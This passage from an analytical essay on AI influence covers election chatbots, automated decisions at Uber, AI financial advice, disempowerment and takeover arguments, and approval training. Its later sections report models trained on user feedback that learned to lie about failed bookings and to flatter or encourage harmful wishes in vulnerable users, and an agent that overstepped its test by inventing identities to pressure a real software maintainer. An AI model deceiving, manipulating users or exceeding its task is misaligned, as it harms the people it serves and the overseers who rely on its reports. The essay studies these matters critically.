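A more persuasive model would make little difference. If the effect were 15.9 points, the most that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for any combination of methods, the average would move by 0.11 points. If the whole 10-point effect lasted, it would move by 0.2. But if the chatbot reached 60% of voters instead of 2%, the average would move by 2 points. The worry would return only if the chatbot reached many more voters, because reach is the only one of these numbers that could grow thirtyfold.

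The effect also looks small when roughly converted into votes. Among a million voters, 20,000 would talk to the chatbot. If one in 25 of them switched, as in the American experiment, 800 people would switch. If a third of the effect lasted, fewer than 300 of them would still intend to switch. The other side's chatbot would also win some of them back.

In this calculation, "reach" means having a full conversation about the subject, not just having the app on a phone. Everyone in Kalla's covert group used the biased chatbot, yet it hardly changed their views. But a small effect on each person can matter if enough people are exposed to it. If a company covertly biased an assistant that half of all voters used, Kalla's estimate implies a shift of about half a percentage point on a policy question after eight weeks. That is 5,000 people in every million, enough to decide a close referendum, although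 the margin of error includes zero.

The midterm results are good evidence against a huge effect, but they are too imprecise to reveal a small one, such as the calculated shift of 0.07 points. Tadepalli argues that if AI had changed minds, the Republicans should have beaten their polls, because they did most of the advertising. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls miss by several points for many reasons, such as who turns out to vote, and nobody could detect a shift of 0.07 points within an error that large. The last polls would already have included any effect that came before them. There was also no control group, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements.

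Some activity may also have gone unnoticed. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some foreign operations might come to light much later and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University, who studies deepfakes, said researchers depend on social media companies for data. He is more worried about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. Once people know fakes are common, they can dismiss real evidence as fake. In a survey reported by NHPR, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election.

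Chatbots can also spread propaganda to people who would otherwise be unlikely to see it. On 20 October, a video that researchers linked to a Russian group falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online.

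In *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations), Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". Chatbots are most likely to make this mistake in a claim's first hours, when nobody has published a reliable rebuttal for them to find. Talarico won anyway. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true is already giving it attention, while people ignore most propaganda.

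### Influence that nobody intended

Most chatbots have no instructions to persuade anyone, but their answers still include some facts and leave out others. In an experiment with 1,912 people, published in *PNAS Nexus*, AI-written summaries of historical events influenced readers' opinions even when the AI had not been told to persuade. The effect of one summary may not matter much, but a popular model's slant can reach anyone who asks it about the same event.

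These effects add up only if they point in the same direction, and some evidence suggests they do. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, each from a different company. Three-quarters discussed a political topic with a model that had not been told to persuade them, and the rest discussed travel. The models had very similar effects on people's views, so even when people use different chatbots, the chatbots' influences may not cancel out.

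Whether that is bad depends on which opinions people end up with. Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and the organisers then survey them again. People with opposing politics can accept this as a fair way to change minds without agreeing on what the answer should be.

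The study used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. About half were about how chatbots should behave, and the others covered topics including taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people said their views had changed. Average opinion tended to move the way it had in those polls. People who had talked about travel instead showed no such pattern, so the change came from discussing the subject.

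This is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbots, at least on these subjects. It doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. Hewitt and colleagues also left out issues such as immigration, because too much had changed since the last poll.

Deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but talking to a model didn't narrow it. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, though not by significantly more than in the travel group. People in a deliberative poll hear from others who disagree with them, whereas a model may tell users what they want to hear. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this tendency, called sycophancy, as a possible cause.

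CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit that found a faint version of the same pattern in people's own ChatGPT accounts. Princeton researchers had 167 people in five states with close Senate races ask the same political questions with ChatGPT's memory on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations. That difference could be chance, and the results are preliminary. If the lean is real, it would mostly cancel out in a national average while leaving people further apart, so it would be hard to detect in election results.

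ChatGPT rarely recommended a candidate. It did so in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards, when the researchers asked who the person should have voted for. Its sources changed much more. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but about a week after the election none did. The new wording of the questions may explain some of this, but a change in sources can reach every user at once.

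### When people ask for advice

Attention is less of an obstacle when people want help with a decision. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. Participants either received information about past inflation, talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, did both, or did neither. Most who talked to the assistant asked about their household budget, and it generally told them to cut back.

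The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But it had little effect on their understanding of economic concepts or how certain they were about inflation. Participants were again part of a study, but they chose what to ask, and the subject was one people have to deal with every week. A woman with a budgeting assistant will ask it whether she can afford a new washing machine, though she may never ask about economic policy.

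The effect can be even stronger when the AI is helping do the work. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. They had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The analysts didn't know that a coin toss had decided which option the assistant would favour for each choice.

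The analysts chose the assistant's option 86% of the time. When it disagreed with an analyst's initial view, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. In their written explanations, 77% of the analysts used the assistant's arguments at least once, but only 15% said so. Anthropic had made the assistant's preferences unusually strong to measure their effect, so everyday influence may be weaker. Both options were also reasonable, which made it easy to defer to the assistant.

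The assistant had less influence on the final decision about whether to expand the programme. When it recommended expansion, 54% of the analysts supported expanding, compared with 36% when it advised against it. By then the analysts had results to compare with the minimum productivity gain required of the programme, which gave them an independent reason to overrule the assistant. However, the assistant's earlier advice may already have affected those results.

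## Can AI gain control simply by being handed decisions?

The analysts in Anthropic's experiment could overrule their assistant because they made the final decision. A lot of software makes the decision itself, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone, and some of it understands very little.

The ranking of social media feeds is the most familiar example. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chose which posts each user saw. For each candidate post, a neural network estimated how likely the user was to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

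Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.17. If the same user has a 5% chance of liking a stranger's insult and a 3% chance of replying angrily, the insult scores 0.43 and appears above the photo. Adding a 0.1% chance that the user reports the insult would lower its score to 0.06 and put the photo first. The network could rank posts this way without having the concept of an insult. It had about 48 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the smallest language model mentioned earlier. X has since changed the system.

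Ranking can determine what people see without changing what they think. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta's cooperation. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources, but how polarised their views were did not change significantly.

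This is a weak form of control over a reader, because she can close the app, and in the European Union the largest platforms must offer at least one feed that isn't based on a profile of her. A woman who sells cakes through Instagram is in a worse position. If the ranking changes and her orders halve, she may never learn why, and she can't leave without losing her remaining customers.

### Uber's drivers

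Software that manages workers goes further, because it can decide whether someone earns anything. In one of the best-documented cases, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on claims by Uber drivers from Britain and Portugal. They sued in the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

Uber's software decided which driver to offer each trip. It collected requests for a few moments and matched them with nearby drivers as a batch to reduce waiting overall. It also set fares, kept track of passengers' ratings and looked for patterns that suggested fraud. When it found one, a driver could lose access to his account and therefore his work.

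An Uber driver could see the trips he was offered, his fares and his average rating, but not why a trip had gone to someone else. The drivers who lost their accounts knew that Uber suspected them of fraud, but the company described the suspicion in general terms and didn't give them the evidence. An accusation like that is hard to contest, because an innocent driver can't explain an odd-looking trip if he doesn't know which trip it was.

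Uber argued that people made the final decision. Members of a risk team in Kraków reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this defence in 2021. The appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that the reviews were much more than a formality, and the drivers had had no opportunity to give their side.

That finding mattered because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a company makes *solely* by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person bring in a human, state their case and contest the outcome. It also has to give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

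The drivers won, and the court ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions, including how it assigned rides and set fares. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets. In October 2023 another Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 because it hadn't fully complied. A person can't readily reverse a decision when challenging it takes years. The drivers had gone to court in October 2020, with help from a union and a campaign group, and waited two and a half years for a ruling.

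The law has changed since. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. That should help the woman with the budgeting assistant, whose landlord wants its rating before he renews her lease. Under the court's reasoning, the firm that produces the rating can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just because the landlord formally makes the decision.

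A 2024 EU directive on platform work gives member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt stronger rules for drivers and couriers. Under these rules, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks, and the people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it. Britain has instead loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows companies to make most automated decisions without meeting any of the GDPR's three conditions, although people can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

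All these rights depend on someone with the time and the power to disagree with the software. A company can comply on paper by hiring a reviewer who has 40 seconds for each case. The reviewer will probably approve nearly all of the software's decisions, right or wrong.

Uber's case is strong evidence for the delegation route. The software used locations, times and probabilities to decide outcomes that drivers couldn't readily notice, refuse or reverse. It could accuse someone of fraud without a concept of honesty, and a better grasp of that concept might have made it less unfair. Uber held the control and exercised it through software that had no ambitions of its own. This supports Emily Bender's complaint about people who say that "AI" takes over.

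### What a better grasp adds

A language model can take on a decision described in a person's own words, whereas Uber's software could settle only questions that engineers had already turned into numbers. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise toward his debt or into a retirement account. It suggested the retirement account, and he took the suggestion. WXXI News' *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that he still sees a human adviser once a year, but that being able to ask ChatGPT at any time calms his anxiety about money.

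He isn't unusual. The data firm J.D. Power surveyed 4,000 people and found that 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. More than a third of those users said the advice helped them make smarter decisions, and about the same share said that about their bank's advice. The largest group of users were people J.D. Power calls "overextended", who may be a bit over budget and have some debt, so they have little money to spare if the advice is wrong.

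Much of the advice seems good. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write requests for help with spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life. The advice moved most people closer to what economists recommend under life-cycle theory, which is roughly to save in good years so that spending doesn't collapse in bad ones. They would build larger reserves, invest more widely in the stock market and take less risk as they aged.

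The models gave worse advice to people who had lost their jobs. They told them to cut spending more sharply than the researchers thought sensible, and didn't suggest using the savings these people had put aside for that situation. The models also recommended riskier investments to men than to women. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings to men and women writing different requests. The other third appeared when the requests differed only in a label giving the person's gender. A woman who asks for advice can't notice this bias because she doesn't see the answer a man would have received.

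Simulations assume that people do what they are told, but *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses records of what investors actually did. A US wealth management platform introduced an assistant that ran on ChatGPT and Gemini, and Baldinger could link customers' conversations with it to their later trades. Using the assistant shifted investment from individual stocks towards index funds, which hold many companies at once, by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return that investors lost through poor diversification, for a given level of risk, fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points among the least diversified.

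Investors chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have started because they had already decided to tidy up their portfolios. Baldinger compares investors who adopted it at different times, which rules out many other explanations but probably not that one. Still, if the assistant did cause the change, people were better off for listening to it, and good results like these would lead them to stop checking its advice.

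A trial by Gorodnichenko and Heil helps explain what people get from such advice. In it, a short conversation with an AI changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their spending. Economists have long found that people's spending responds only weakly to what they expect prices to do. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that people often don't know what to do with a forecast. Someone who expects 5% inflation could buy a car now, pay off part of the mortgage or move money out of a bank account, and may end up doing none of these. The AI gave people a plan for acting on their forecast, but the conversation hardly improved their understanding of the economics, so they were little better able to judge that plan.

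That is a small step towards delegation, though the trial can't show how much of it is due to AI, because no group received the same advice from a leaflet or a human. The AI also had no reason to prefer one answer to another, as a shop's AI assistant would. An article in ProMarket, a publication about competition and regulation, gives the example of an assistant asked for black T-shirts under 15 euros. It said it had some, then suggested spending "just a bit more" on one that would last longer. Users spent more, found the advice helpful and didn't detect any manipulation. An assistant with permission to buy the shirt could choose the more expensive one without suggesting it first.

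### What people hand over to Claude

Financial decisions are easier to study than decisions about health or relationships because they leave records. The best evidence on these more private decisions comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't her own, or acts against her values. Suppose a town is deciding whether to clear a forest. An AI could falsely tell a resident that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into saying that jobs matter more than wildlife when she doesn't believe it. Or she could be busy, ask the AI to write her comment to the council, and send it even though she doesn't agree with what it says. The researchers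 could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user who came back and said she regretted sending a message.

| What could be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
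|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but chatbots have a lot of conversations. At 100 million a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day. The rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software development did, and these made up about 40% of all use.

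The "actions" category is closest to delegation. In the most common pattern, Claude wrote a complete message or script and the user appeared to send it unchanged. Some users did this for 50 or 100 exchanges in a romance, with Claude telling them what to write, which emojis to use and how long to wait before replying. The researchers summarise about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many then regretted it, and the summary includes the phrase "It wasn't me".

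These users asked Claude what to say, and asked again at the next step, so Claude didn't have to persuade them. Similarly, when Claude contributed to false beliefs, it usually did so by enthusiastically confirming what users already suspected, and seldom by inventing things.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a concern for a company that trains models partly on user approval. But a thumbs-up records how someone felt at the time, and people may later regret a message they liked at first. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this set, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more.

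Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own models to do it. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. A model that fails to detect flattery in its own replies may also miss it when rating a transcript. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The screening also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Anthropic has an obvious interest in low numbers, although it did publish unflattering ones, and two of the four authors work elsewhere.

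The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one case. But the cases are probably concentrated among far fewer people, many of them in distress, who may each have dozens. One week of separate transcripts isn't enough to tell which is true.

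In most of the cases the study found, users delegated decisions but could stop by closing the window, so the AI didn't control them. The exceptions are people who seem unable to stop. Some asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and were distressed at the thought of losing access to it. They can refuse its advice in principle, but not easily.

### When institutions stop needing people

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote Anthropic's study, had already helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which makes an argument about whole societies delegating decisions to AI. The paper begins with the question of why institutions serve people. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but institutions also can't function without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom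 can strike, leave, refuse or revolt.

According to the paper, the need shrinks as AI takes over more of that work. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its pricing may lose business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that answers benefit claims by hand will be slower than one that automates them. These economic changes also affect politics, because companies that earn most of the money can lobby for the rules they want, while people who no longer earn much have less to bargain with. All of this can happen without any person intending it or any AI system planning it.

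Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less responsive to those citizens. But Norway found oil and stayed a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens if they were strong beforehand. Pensioners are another problem for the argument. Most economies don't need their work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a pensioner's vote counts only as long as the police, the courts and the civil service are staffed by people who would refuse to ignore it. Nobody can test that answer yet, because no state has replaced those people with AI.

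Other critics doubt that the need for people will shrink that much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising it. If they are right, institutions will still need people, and there will be time to adapt the rules. This is a difficulty for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which depends on AI replacing human labour much more completely than earlier machines did. But the reviewers in Kraków had supervisory jobs of this kind, and people can keep such jobs without having much say in what the software does.

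Sharma and colleagues suggest that people could compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, more of the economy could drift away from what people want even while humans still do the jobs. When users handed decisions or actions to Claude, work and careers were the second most common subject, after personal relationships. But we can't tell from transcripts whether such teams outcompete people who work without AI.

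### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI gaining power does not necessarily mean people lose it, because there are two kinds of power. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, while power *to* do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something by definition. But both parties can gain power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and her patients can do more too.

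The usual argument, which Hinton also makes, is that AI systems will seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal. This argument is about the power to do things, so even if AI systems acquire a great deal of it, people won't necessarily lose any.

Bales then looks for better reasons why they might. Resources can be scarce, so a system that acquires land or energy may leave less for everyone else. A system might also seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. This second reason applies mainly to systems within a limited range of ability. A weak system couldn't overpower anyone, and a strong enough one would have little use for human workers and face little threat from people. Even within that range, trade may take fewer resources than force, as it often does between countries.

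The worst outcomes Bales considers are that people can no longer build decent lives, or that humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes. Whether either happens depends largely on how ambitious the AI systems' goals are. A stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to take everything it can, while one that aims to give advice on a single trade within the next minute does not. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants Bostrom's assumptions about capable systems with unlimited goals, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

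His distinction fits the budgeting assistant well. In its first months, the assistant gives the woman more power to do things, because she saves money she would have spent. Once the bank and the landlord require its approval, it also gives someone power over her. Under Bales's definition, the ability to refuse her is enough for that power to exist, even if the assistant approves every request she ever makes, so she might not notice anything wrong for years.

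He says he is writing about AI systems that seize power. In his footnotes he allows that many systems with modest goals might together do what one ambitious system would, but he leaves that for another paper. That possibility is the closest to *Gradual Disempowerment* and to her situation. Her bank, landlord and employer might each use a different system with a narrow task and no aim to control her, and she could still find that nobody at any of the three can change a decision.

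## Where would an aim to steer people come from?

Nobody in that example sets out to control the woman, but step 5 of the argument requires an aim. The most obvious source is the operator, who may want votes or sales. Developers can also accidentally create something that works like an aim if they train a model on its users' approval. An AI agent may also start influencing people because doing so helps it finish an unrelated task.

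### Operators and the posts people write

Operators have a motive to steer people but have difficulty getting their attention, as Kalla's experiment with a covert chatbot showed. A tool that edits what people write to one another avoids this problem, because the writer's friends will read the post anyway.

LinkedIn offered an AI tool for rewriting users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such tools affect opinions in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. The Oxford Internet Institute led the work, and the team presented it at a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*. In the paper's opening example, someone writes that AI might be useful for personalising education, and the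 tool returns a post urging everyone to embrace it. The writer finds the new version more engaging and publishes it.

The researchers told nine models to rewrite human-written texts on 13 contested topics while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its resemblance to texts that people had already labelled. The main analysis covered only the rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

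The rewrites still shifted, mostly in the same direction across different companies' models: towards gun control, feminism and the legalisation of marijuana, and away from atheism and the death penalty. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted its editing (a correlation of 0.41). The models expressed positive opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to weaken other people's support for it. No human readers scored the rewrites, so it isn't clear how many writers would notice the difference.

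Presumably nobody asked for these slants, but an operator can easily choose one. When Tsirtsis and colleagues put a political viewpoint at the top of the instructions, the edits shifted towards that viewpoint. The models' lean in favour of abortion weakened, and even reversed, as the viewpoint became more conservative.

### One guideline in Grok's instructions

X has a feature that uses its AI model, Grok, to explain posts. X publishes the instructions Grok receives, so the researchers could rebuild the feature. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Each explanation contained three claims, and another model judged which side each of the 1,170 claims supported.

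Most claims about pro-life posts supported the post and 4% opposed it, compared with 35% and 10% for pro-choice posts. A claim was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

The researchers removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One guideline told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects.) Removing it reduced the imbalance from 24 points to about 4, which could have been chance.

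That guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have thought about the subject. The audit therefore shows that an operator can tilt an AI's output by doing very little, but not that X meant to tilt it this way. It also covered only one topic and used posts from 2016.

### How a small slant could spread

A slightly slanted post hardly matters alone. To see what happens when many people use the same tool, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread through a network. Everyone repeatedly updates their opinion like this:

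new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in friends' posts

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Without AI, the posts show what friends really think. With AI, each post moves a little towards the opinion that the tool treats as neutral:

opinion in post = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.50, λ is 0.3, m is 0.9 and the tool's neutral point is 0.70. The first edit moves each post from 0.50 to 0.52. People read one another's posts and move to 0.514. The tool then edits their next posts too, and after this second round everyone is at about 0.523. Opinion eventually settles at about 0.538, a total shift nearly twice the 0.02 from the first edit. If people are less stubborn and λ is 0.1, opinion settles at about 0.595, a shift nearly five times the first edit.

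When everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the general multiplier is:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

It can't exceed 1 if λ is 0.5 or more, so the network amplifies the slant only if people give their friends' posts more weight than their own starting view.

The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits based on those of one of Google's models. When 60% of the simulated users let the AI edit everything they posted, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's average one-off bias. But simulated users hear no news and never lose interest in the subject, and real users might reject the edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues say a large study on a real platform is still needed.

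The simulation does suggest a plausible way around the attention problem. Switching to a competitor's tool might not help much, because the models had such similar slants.

### Training on approval

Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, something scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score is a thumbs-up from the user, a model can earn more of them by giving better answers, but also by talking her into a plan that pleases her today or keeping her from finding out that something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up counts the same either way, so training strengthens whichever behavior earns it. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead her and without the model planning to.

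*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this in four settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other models played the users and supplied the feedback.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
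| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Say it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, partly because the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Many real people would object to a therapist who recommended drugs.

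The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only some users would reward encouragement. Background notes, which the model could read, implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. When two users differed only in these character traits, it encouraged only the susceptible one. The effect also appeared when the groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

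This is a version of step 2, but the model needed far less insight than a digital twin does. It only had to find a clue that distinguished two kinds of user, and training produced the rest of its behavior.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither fully solved the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead.

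Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from those before training.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so this is weak evidence about the model's motives. But it suggests that a developer looking for openly malicious plans could find none in a model that is doing harm.

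### What researchers have found since

The experiment had no real users, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters. Later work has made the result more precise but has the same two weaknesses. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, 2026) asked what happens when a model can't tell which users want validation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault.

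Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, and each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also sided more often with blameless posters, so it had lowered its standard for everyone rather than lost its ability to tell the two kinds of poster apart. Asking for honesty barely helped. The model became 11 points more likely to side with at-fault posters who asked it to say if they were wrong, and 13 points more likely to side with those who didn't ask.

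When the simulated users' goals were stated during training, the model singled out certain users, as in the earlier study. It sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. So training a model on approval can lead it to flatter users in general or only some of them, depending on what information it has about them.

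Chatbots with memory can have a lot of information about their users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues gave 14 already trained models a message that called for some correction. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message made the models 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they shouldn't. The experiment involved no new training, so it can't show that approval training caused the effect.

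The same study weakens the popular explanation that models flatter people because people reward flattery. Users of the website Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable of two answers 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time, and in the remaining cases the two were equally agreeable. Agreement was often appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23 points. In another dataset, for which researchers recruited people in five countries to represent diverse values, it trailed by 2 points. The danger therefore depends on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to judge.

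Human approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before developers train them on human preferences.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

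The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's memory had made the problem worse in some cases. This early assessment doesn't show how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it despite the testers' concerns. The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped shape the model.

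This is the best evidence that approval training can go wrong with real people. OpenAI noticed within days, probably because the flattery was so widespread. A model that encouraged only 2% of its users would have been much harder to catch. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave worrying conversations with Claude more thumbs-ups than average, which suggests that the incentive still exists.

Still, sycophancy steers people further in the direction they already lean, so a sycophantic model encourages one man to quit his job and another to keep his. If a company rewarded its model for sales or time spent in the app, the model would push people more consistently. That aim would be the company's own, even if nobody had written it into the model's instructions.

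### An agent that invented people

An AI agent is a model that works through many steps of a task by itself. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an agent had tried to manipulate a real person during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a practice network, but it instead tried to get a harmful change accepted into a real, public software project. It looked up the people who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

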